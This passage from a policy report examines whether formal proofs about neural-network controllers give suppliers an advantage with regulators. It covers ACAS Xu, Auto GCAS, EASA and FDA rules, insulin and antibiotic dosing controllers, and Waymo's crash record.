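Bak and Tran tested the networks under easy conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that responded immediately and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually within a minute, and they recurred when Bak and Tran replayed the cases on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the network commanded a turn that took it back into that path.

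Bak and Tran obtained a proof for the rounded system after limiting the drone's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof excludes nearly every drone that might carry the system. They found another collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

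The same study shows that testing can miss collisions. Engineers had originally evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size without sensor noise, drawing evenly from all permitted conditions. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when they were converging in height, so most of those batches would have found none.

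An authority might be less concerned than this suggests. Engineers judge collision-avoidance systems largely by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system in realistic encounters. A fast jet rarely chases a very slow drone, so a system that fails in that case may still prevent far more collisions than it causes. Bak and Tran object that a system can score well on this measure and still steer an aircraft into a collision that would not otherwise have happened. But because the measure tolerates some collisions, a proof of no collisions is more than suppliers have been required to provide, and a supplier would have to persuade an authority to want it.

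There is no public record that the networks entered service. The ACAS Xu standard, published in 2020, keeps the tables, and both papers describe the networks as an early prototype. The networks have mainly been used as a test problem for verification tools.

### A monitor that overrides the pilot

ASTM International, another standards body, has a practice that lets applicants avoid proving anything about the network. F3269, first published in 2017 for drones, describes how to put runtime assurance into an aircraft. The applicant then needs the expensive evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small enough to trace line by line. The applicant still has to persuade the authority that the monitor catches everything that matters.

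The best evidence that such a design can work in flight comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no learned component. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot. Between 1992 and 2004, F-16s flew into the ground 34 times, killing 24 people, according to a test squadron member quoted by DefenceTalk. Many pilots in such crashes are distracted, disoriented or unconscious after a hard turn. Auto GCAS uses GPS to compare the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and takes over at the last instant to pull up, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin. Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

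The system must wait until the last instant to pull up. If it acted early, it would interfere with low flying, and pilots would learn to switch it off. The developers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing the crash. Mehmood and colleagues' second theorem, that the monitor never interferes with a recoverable command, addresses the same concern.

The approval rested on flight tests. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat branch, reports that the laboratory's development tests ended in autumn 2010 after 103 evaluated flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. With 95% confidence, 1,670 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560, a far weaker bound than one in a billion. The Air Force could accept this because the system acts only when a crash is otherwise likely, so an occasional failure to act leaves the pilot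 no worse off than without it. That reasoning does not apply to a network that flies the aircraft all the time.

By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software and it had saved four pilots. Defence Blog later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved. F-35s began receiving it in 2019, and Asia Times reported that it reached the Air Force's version seven years ahead of schedule.

Auto GCAS also had a buyer that would bear the cost of its failures, since the Air Force owns the aircraft and employs the pilots. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that every dollar spent on the system saved $65 in replacement aircraft. Unlike in electricity, those savings went to the organisation that bought the system.

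Ground avoidance is also an easy case for a monitor because the ground doesn't move and has already been mapped. A monitor for ACAS Xu would have to determine whether a turn leads to a collision with another aircraft that may also turn, which is the problem the networks were meant to solve.

### What the new rules cover

EASA's May 2023 roadmap sorts AI by how much it leaves for people to do (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 AI runs operations with little or no real-time human intervention.

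EASA began with concept papers, which are guidance. By the time of the roadmap, it was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product when the general rules don't fit. The second issue, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. A proposed third issue, opened to comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

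Rules that apply to everyone are further off. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness that covers Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to publish its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on the agency's September conference. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to each part of aviation, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave its date as 2026. The EU's AI Act puts some pressure on the timetable. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act leaves civil aviation mainly to its own legislation, and that duties for AI in the safety components of products start on 2 August 2028.

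The FAA has published less than EASA, and its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out planned work rather than requirements. It proposes to start with low-risk uses, work within existing approval processes and rely on industry standards where they exist. It has no equivalent of EASA's four levels, but it separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. A proof about fixed weights applies only to learned systems.

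Both authorities are waiting for the industry standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what the existing standards lacked. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025. Slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report that month still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE expects a companion report on reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

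These documents are appearing in an order that doesn't help the bet. A proof is worth most at Level 3, where nobody is there to correct the controller, and so far EASA has addressed that level only in draft guidance. Many controllers also learn by trial and error, but the 2025 proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples. The ACAS Xu networks would fall within that limit because they learned from a table. Most of the systems now coming forward are assistants, which have little need for a proof because the pilot can reject a bad suggestion. Kairós Aeroespacial, one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September conference, says of its cockpit tool, "The pilot remains the decision-maker."

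### Does a proof earn anything?

EASA allows formal proof as evidence for a learned component but does not require it. With the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, it ran a project to find out which formal methods could serve as what it calls "efficient means of compliance" with its guidance. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the resulting report concludes that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, for a set of key certification objectives. The report deliberately recommends no particular tool.

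That is more than Ofgem offers a battery company, but the saving is limited. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA also asks for evidence on how the developers chose and labelled their data, how people will oversee the system and how the operator will notice when conditions change. A proof replaces none of this. It could shorten robustness testing, but no public figure shows by how much. In the invented example where a proof costs 130 and conventional assurance costs 100, the buyer might avoid only 20 or 30 of the 100.

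One principle in the same EASA paper could help more. When an approved organisation uses an AI tool, the tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety activity relies on the output unchecked, the organisation must qualify the tool to match the risk. Certificates rest on similar reasoning, and an applicant who used AI to search for proofs might need to qualify only the proof-checker. Katz and colleagues hoped as early as 2017 to produce proofs that other programs could check.

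### Daedalean's decade

The Swiss company Daedalean, which started work in 2016, shows how long approval can take even with the authorities' help. In 2020 it published a joint study with EASA that defined a framework called learning assurance, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Learning assurance extends assurance to the data and the training process, and EASA's later guidance builds on it.

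Daedalean's first product for civil cockpits was to be PilotEye, developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. PilotEye uses cameras and neural networks to spot other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't broadcast their position. According to the company's account in Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft, with EASA reviewing the application in parallel. Avidyne had certified traffic-warning equipment before, but never with a neural network.

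In an interview with Alex Scerri for the magazine *Vertical* at the 2025 Paris air show, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur called certification "the big unsolved debate in aviation" and said that Daedalean now had a method, developed with both authorities. Neither authority has announced an approval or a refusal of PilotEye, and neither company has published what the application cost.

In August 2025, the drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for $225 million in cash and shares, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). The sale closed in December, four years after the application to the FAA. Work on civil aviation was to continue, but ASDNews (2025) reported that the deal would greatly speed up military uses such as navigation without satellite signals and guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles.

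The price shows that the technology had value without a civil certificate. It is little evidence of demand for proofs, because PilotEye was never a good candidate for one. Nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels are a glider, so there is no specification to prove. The ACAS Xu networks had a specification because they imitated an existing table, but the industry could do without the networks because it already had the table.

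## Does proof give an advantage in medical devices?

No maker is publicly known to have won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a learned controller on the strength of a formal proof. The FDA already lets software set a patient's doses of a dangerous drug without anyone approving each one, and it has accepted a mathematical model of the human body in place of animal experiments for testing such software. These facts make medicine look like a promising market for verified AI, but the FDA's rules for these dosing controllers require clinical data and never mention formal proof.

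### Two hazards and a slow drug

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up sugar from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, supplies it using a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose every few minutes. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Too much insulin can push glucose below 70, and patients can then lose consciousness, fall into a coma or die. Too little can keep it above 180 for long periods, which damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart, and a severe lack causes ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. A small dose is therefore not automatically safe.

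Insulin also acts slowly. *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, reports that insulin infused under the skin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the blood, has its greatest effect after about 75 minutes and can persist for four hours. Paoletti's *Data-Driven Robust Control of Insulin Therapy* explains that the sensor readings are late too, because the sensor measures glucose under the skin, which lags behind glucose in the blood. The controller also does not know when the patient will eat or exercise, the paper adds.

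Suppose someone eats 70 grams of carbohydrate without telling their artificial pancreas. Glucose is already climbing when the sensor shows a rise, and insulin delivered then will have most of its effect an hour or more later. If the controller gives too much insulin, it cannot remove the excess the way an overcharged battery can discharge. It can only stop the pump and wait, while the patient eats sugar if necessary. Many of these devices are therefore hybrids, in which the patient still reports meals and the controller handles the rest.

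### What the FDA requires

The FDA initially puts a new type of device in class III, its highest-risk category, regardless of the device's actual risk. The maker can then reach the American market in several ways.

| Route | When it applies | Main evidence | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The device stays in class III | The maker's own proof of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials | Medtronic 670G |
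| De Novo classification | No equivalent device exists, but the risk is moderate | Evidence that general rules and special controls are enough | Control-IQ |
| 510(k) clearance | An equivalent device is already on the market | Comparison with that device, called the predicate, plus any special controls | Omnipod 5 |

Tandem Diabetes Care requested De Novo classification of its Control-IQ controller on 15 July 2019, and the FDA granted it on 13 December. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the classification to the regulations. The classification let later makers cite Control-IQ as a predicate and use the less burdensome 510(k) route if they met the same special controls.

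Those controls require clinical data for every use the maker wants to claim, collected in realistic conditions from the kind of people who will use the device. The maker must also secure the device's communications, show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops, and run a study showing that patients can operate the device safely. A traceability analysis must link every hazard to a measure that controls it, much as DO-178C links requirements to code. For hidden flaws in the software, the FDA prescribes "robust software validation testing".

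The regulation repeatedly qualifies its requirements with the words "appropriate, as determined by FDA". Officials could therefore accept a proof as part of the software evidence, but a device maker cannot count on this.

Some of the required behaviour already resembles runtime assurance. According to the medical software firm Innolitics, when the Omnipod 5 controller has received no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the patient's preprogrammed basal rate, the slow background flow of insulin, until valid readings return. This backup is simple enough to need no elaborate verification.

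The FDA took 400 days to clear the Omnipod 5 controller, but updates and simpler products can go faster. A later submission for the Omnipod 5 algorithm took 176 days (FDA, 2025), and the FDA cleared a Medtronic low-glucose prediction algorithm 74 days after the date on its application (FDA, 2026). These figures exclude the time that makers spent on clinical studies beforehand.

### Changing a model after approval

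A maker that retrains its model may have to ask for permission again. To avoid a new submission for every change, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another submission. Makers can use such a plan on any of the three routes, though changes outside it can still require a new application, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes.

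A predetermined change control plan is the most natural place for a proof in the FDA's system. Retraining changes a network's weights but need not change the safety specification or the patient model, so a maker could promise to run the same verifier on every new version and release only those that pass. A test on stored data would have to be large to give much evidence about rare overdoses, and a new clinical trial for each version would defeat the purpose of the plan. The FDA would still have to agree that the proved property was worth relying on.

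### What kind of AI the FDA has authorised

Few of the products on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices resemble an insulin controller. After its update of 4 September 2026, the list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs. MedTech Dive counted 331 authorisations in 2025, the most in any year. A study of the list covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images.

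Most of these devices were cleared through 510(k), which compares a new device with an older one. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 96% of the 1,247 devices on an earlier list came through this route. Makers of software that reads scans typically test it on stored images and compare its answers with those of specialists. Public information about such tests is often limited. IntuitionLabs reports an audit of 691 devices that found gaps in what makers disclosed about study design, sample size, randomised trials and patient outcomes.

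The size of the list is therefore weak evidence of the size of the market for proofs. Like PilotEye, a program that looks for tumours has no mathematical specification to prove it against. An insulin controller has a one-line specification, but these controllers are a small part of the medical device market.

### Formal work on insulin

Neural networks can model the patient as well as act as the controller. Dutta and colleagues trained small networks to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead from the previous three hours of readings and insulin doses. One network predicted the average, and others predicted upper and lower limits that the real value should rarely cross, such as one time in 20. Every five minutes, an optimiser searched for an insulin schedule that kept the predicted limits within a safe range, and the pump gave the first dose. If the optimiser found no schedule, it relaxed some of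 the constraints, and as a last resort it returned to a safe infusion such as the basal rate or shut off the pump.

The optimiser's answer is exact, but the limits are estimates learned from data, so the method does not prove that real glucose will stay in range. Dutta and colleagues tested it in 2,580 simulated runs. When networks trained on real patients' records simulated those patients, glucose was in range 68.9% of the time, and 2.7% of runs ended in low blood sugar. With virtual patients from the simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal trials, glucose was in range 92.95% of the time, and about 2% of runs ended in low blood sugar.

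The real records covered 40 nights from each of 17 patients. Dutta and colleagues discarded any night on which a patient had needed sugar to treat low glucose, since the sugar would have distorted the readings. As a result, the networks learned their lower limits from data that left out the most dangerous nights.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, give an actual proof, although their controller is a set of formulas with no learned component. Their model of the patient has three quantities: glucose, the insulin in the blood and the delayed effect of that insulin. If $G$ is the distance of glucose from the patient's resting level $G_b$, then it changes at the rate

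$$\dot G = -S_G\,G - X\,(G + G_b) + D,$$

where $S_G$ is the strength of the body's own tendency to return to rest, $X$ is the effect of insulin and $D$ is sugar arriving from food. The controller aims for no insulin effect when glucose is below the middle of the range, at 125 mg/dL, and for the maximum at 180.

The equation shows why low glucose is harder to rule out. In a patient with a resting level of 80 mg/dL and the average $S_G$ of 0.028 per minute, when glucose is at 70 mg/dL and there is no food, the body pushes it up by 0.28 mg/dL per minute, while insulin already in the body pulls it down by $70X$. Glucose recovers only if $X$ is below 0.004. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the controller has to keep $X$ low enough beforehand. In a patient whose $S_G$ is 30% lower, the upward push is only about 0.2 mg/dL per minute.

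Singh and colleagues derive six inequalities that link the controller's settings to the pump's capacity, the largest meal and the range of patients. They prove that when all six hold, glucose stays between 70 and 180 indefinitely for any patient and any meals within the stated bounds. In 300 simulations with the same three-quantity model, glucose never left that range, even when patient characteristics varied by up to 30% and meals came an hour early or late.

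They then ran the controller on a more realistic 13-quantity simulator, which the proof does not cover. With three unreported meals, six virtual patients spent an average of 93.4% of the time in range. Glucose never fell below 70, but it was above 180 for 6.6% of the time, or about 95 minutes a day. The proof rules out glucose above 180 in the simpler model. Singh and colleagues call extending the proof to the larger model an open problem. They also leave for later work the sensor delay and the delay of insulin under the skin, which are a large part of what makes glucose control hard.

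The proof also assumes that $D$ is never negative. This is reasonable for meals, which can only raise glucose, but exercise can lower it. The guarantee covers exercise only if changing the patient's parameters within the stated ranges captures its whole effect. On the Omnipod 5, patients can select an activity setting that reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL.

### A verified neural network for antibiotics

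The clearest recent proof about a learned drug controller concerns vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood is too high. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to choose a dose every 12 hours. It uses the drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. If $c$ is the current concentration and $f(c)$ the dose, they require

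$$c + K f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}},$$

where $K$ converts a dose into the highest concentration it can add. The condition is linear in the dose, so Marabou, a neural network verifier, can check it.

The rest of the argument holds over any length of time and works much like a barrier certificate. Each dose has passed its peak before the next one, so the drug already in the blood can only decline. If the level is safe when the network chooses a dose, the condition keeps it safe until the next decision, when the same reasoning applies. Sirman and colleagues checked this part in Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies mathematical proofs line by line. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) uses a similar drug-dosing network to show how neural network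 verifiers and proof assistants can each handle part of a proof.

Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an assumption, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. They also treat vancomycin as an oral drug, whereas hospitals give it by drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Their proof uses a fixed value for the volume through which the drug spreads, although in their training simulations it depended on the patient's age and weight. If a patient's real volume is 20% smaller than that value, a dose calculated to reach the limit exactly would exceed it by 25%.

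The proof does not require the patient to receive enough antibiotic, so a controller that gave almost none would pass. Sirman and colleagues did not test how well their controller treats infections, because they only wanted to show that the verification works. They add that the time needed to train the network and prove its properties limits the method's appeal to industry unless a safety-critical property has to be verified. Such a one-sided proof would be worth less for insulin, since withholding the drug is itself dangerous.

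### Patients the controller has not met

The strongest argument against relying on proofs in medical devices is that patients differ. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested diabetes controllers, trained with eight reinforcement learning methods designed to respect safety limits, on simulated patients who were not in the training data. Controllers that had met the limits in training often broke them with the new patients. The controllers were not formally verified, but a proof about a model of the training patients would not have covered the new ones either.

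Kwon and colleagues then added a runtime shield. It uses a network that adapts to the individual patient to predict how glucose would respond to each of the controller's preferred actions, and it discourages those that seem to lead out of range. Time in range rose by 13 to 14% for two of the stronger methods. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) also reports that a safety filter based on probabilistic forecasts improved control in simulation.

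The shield resembles the monitor in runtime assurance but offers no guarantee, because it makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them and its forecasts come from another trained network. Kwon and colleagues switch the predictive check off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors made it overreact. The controller therefore has no safeguard in the range where glucose first becomes dangerously low, until a fixed rule forces sugar and blocks insulin below 60.

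### What a trial shows that a proof does not

Clinical trials account for variation between patients by testing the controller on real people. The main trial of Control-IQ, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to use either the controller or a pump with a sensor for six months. Among the 112 who used Control-IQ, time in range rose from 61% to 71%, while it stayed at 59% in the other group. The 71% is well below the 93.4% from Singh and colleagues' simulations, but it comes from people who forget to report meals, catch colds and dislodge their sensors. Innolitics describes a clinical study of a later version, which mainly aimed to show that the controller was not inferior to its predecessor.

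No participant in the 2019 trial had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but 112 people over six months add up to only 56 years of use. With 95% confidence, that rules out only rates above about one episode in 19 years, and many patients will wear such a device for longer. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of use without an episode. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin "can still occur" despite the assessment, as MobiHealthNews reported.

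A proof could cover those rare cases, including combinations of meals and insulin that nobody in a trial experienced. Records from everyday use can also reveal rare harms. If 100,000 people use a controller for a year, they produce 100,000 patient-years of data, and the FDA can require makers to collect it. But the data are less useful after a software update, and they arrive only after patients have taken the risk. A proof is therefore most useful for the first users of a new version, and for a controller fitted to one person, which no trial could test in advance.

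### What a maker could gain

A proof would probably not speed up a first approval, because clinical data are compulsory and a proof would at most shorten the software review. But the maker of a learned controller might need one to win 510(k) clearance. The controllers now sold in the US use conventional algorithms, as far as their makers have disclosed, so a neural network would have to be compared with an older kind of device. The maker would then have to show that the different technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The obvious question about a network is how it will behave in unusual conditions, and a proof could answer part of it.

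The regulation leaves some room for a proof to widen the permitted use. A controller's label must warn against use in children unless clinical data "or other available information" show that it is safe for them. A maker that wants approval for several types of insulin may submit a justification instead of testing each one. A proof that covers a range of patient and drug characteristics might help in both situations. But the maker would need to know the range for children or for the new insulin, which comes from clinical studies.

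A device maker's liability depends more on the regulatory route than on the evidence. The US Supreme Court held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance does not generally protect makers from injury claims under state law, and in 2008 that full premarket approval largely does. A proof changes neither ruling, though it could help a maker show that it took care. Its written assumptions would also help the plaintiff. If a patient collapsed after a run, for example, a lawyer could point to the assumption that $D$ is never negative.

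No insurer is publicly known to pay more for an insulin controller because it has a formal proof. Patients and doctors can compare time in range, comfort and the number of alarms, and a proof improves none of these directly. A maker could charge for a proof more easily if it allowed the company to sell a system that never requires users to report meals, because patients would notice the difference every day. Singh and colleagues designed their controller for unreported meals, but the maker of such a system would still have to test it on people who eat without reporting their meals.

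## Can unverified AI win the same customers?

Unverified AI already has customers in one regulated safety-critical market. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers through American cities, and the authorities that allow them rely on test miles, crash records and written arguments rather than proof of how the cars will behave. The taxis use learned systems built for one job, not general AI, but they show that a supplier can enter such a market without verification. Hospitals, a grid operator and a nuclear plant also use language models, mostly to advise staff.

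### How much testing is enough

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability $p$. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. If that chance is 5% or less, an engineer who sees a clean record can reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The borderline value is

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

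Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the limit of one in 560 for Auto GCAS's 1,670 clean pull-ups.

Testing can support aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours only if $3/n$ is no more than one in a billion, so $n$ must be at least three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to reach that total. At an assumed $1,000 an hour, the flying would cost $3 trillion. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking, any change to the software would restart the count.

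The battery company has an easier task. If the network company could tolerate one voltage violation per battery every ten years, 30 battery-years without a violation would be enough, and 30 batteries could supply them in a year. That is probably cheaper than a proof. But the rule assumes independent trials under the same conditions as future use. Thirty batteries in one town are all exposed to the same sunny afternoons, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent ones, and a year of records from streets with few solar panels is poor evidence about a street with many.

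So testing can compete with proof where the tolerable failure rate is not extremely low and a supplier can collect a lot of experience at low risk. Driverless cars meet the first condition better than aircraft do, because regulators compare them with human drivers. The human-driver figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) work out to one involvement in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles on ordinary streets. At 20 miles an hour, that is one every 2.3 million hours, over 400 times the rate aviation allows for catastrophic failures.

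### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

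| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports required by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would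 be about 74%.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but others have reached a similar one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied the years 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that driverless car companies had to report minor scrapes that a human driver would ignore. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and well-known brand. They judged that about 22% would or might have been reported. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

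The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the method. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, whereas IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes. Besides counting different crashes, the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, where Waymo's cars did not operate at the time. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

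Critics have other reasons to discount the figures. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS count, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a rate below this benchmark does not make a service "safe". They could study only Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage data.

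The evidence is weakest on deaths. At the human rate, Waymo would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. It was in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Instead, it replayed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes people make, but replaying crashes caused by people cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make.

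A crash record also mixes many versions of the software, whereas a proof covers only one. Waymo pools its versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each.

Insurers with enough data on liability claims can price the risk of an autonomous vehicle without a proof. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, which compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and the reductions were almost as large compared with drivers of the newest cars. The paper addresses the harder problem of pricing the risk when operating conditions change.

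### How California gives permission

No federal agency approves a driverless system before it goes on the road. NHTSA investigates defects afterwards and can order recalls, while states decide who may operate. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages, as its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes. A company tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and may apply for commercial deployment after that. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck.

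By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash over both phases would support a rate below about one crash per 33,000 miles. Human drivers average one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles, so the test could not rule out a car that crashed seven times as often as they do.

The safety case therefore matters more. This is a structured argument, which the company must also prepare, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Waymo says its safety case describes the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. It is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". A safety case could include a proof, but California does not require one.

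After deployment, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. According to the law firm Covington (2026), seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, require a modified permit, with further mileage and documents. Regulators let a service start small, watch it and restrict it when something goes wrong. Passengers and other road users bear some of the risk while the evidence accumulates. Aviation authorities would find that risk hard to accept, because one aircraft failure could kill hundreds of people.

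### Freeways and school buses

Waymo's favourable figures come from surface streets and don't cover its later problems on freeways. It opened its freeway service in November 2025 and paused it in May 2026 over construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In June it recalled 3,871 of its driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), and in July it resumed freeway service.

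The fix did not last. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three taxis had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and that another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states.

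Waymo's trouble with school buses followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the whole fleet. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

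A proof would probably not have prevented the freeway incidents, because nobody can write a specification for what a closed construction zone looks like, just as nobody can for PilotEye's gliders. A proof would have been more likely to prevent the school-bus fault. The cars had usually begun to stop, so they had presumably recognised the bus, and "stay stopped while the lights flash" is a simple specification. A small monitor could enforce it as long as the cameras kept detecting the lights. California's new rules contain a similar requirement that every driverless car leave an area within two minutes when emergency officials close it electronically.

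Waymo has lost part of its market because of these failures, but it still serves surface streets, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A competitor offering a proof would have to show the same thing about its own cars.

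### Advice to staff and direct control

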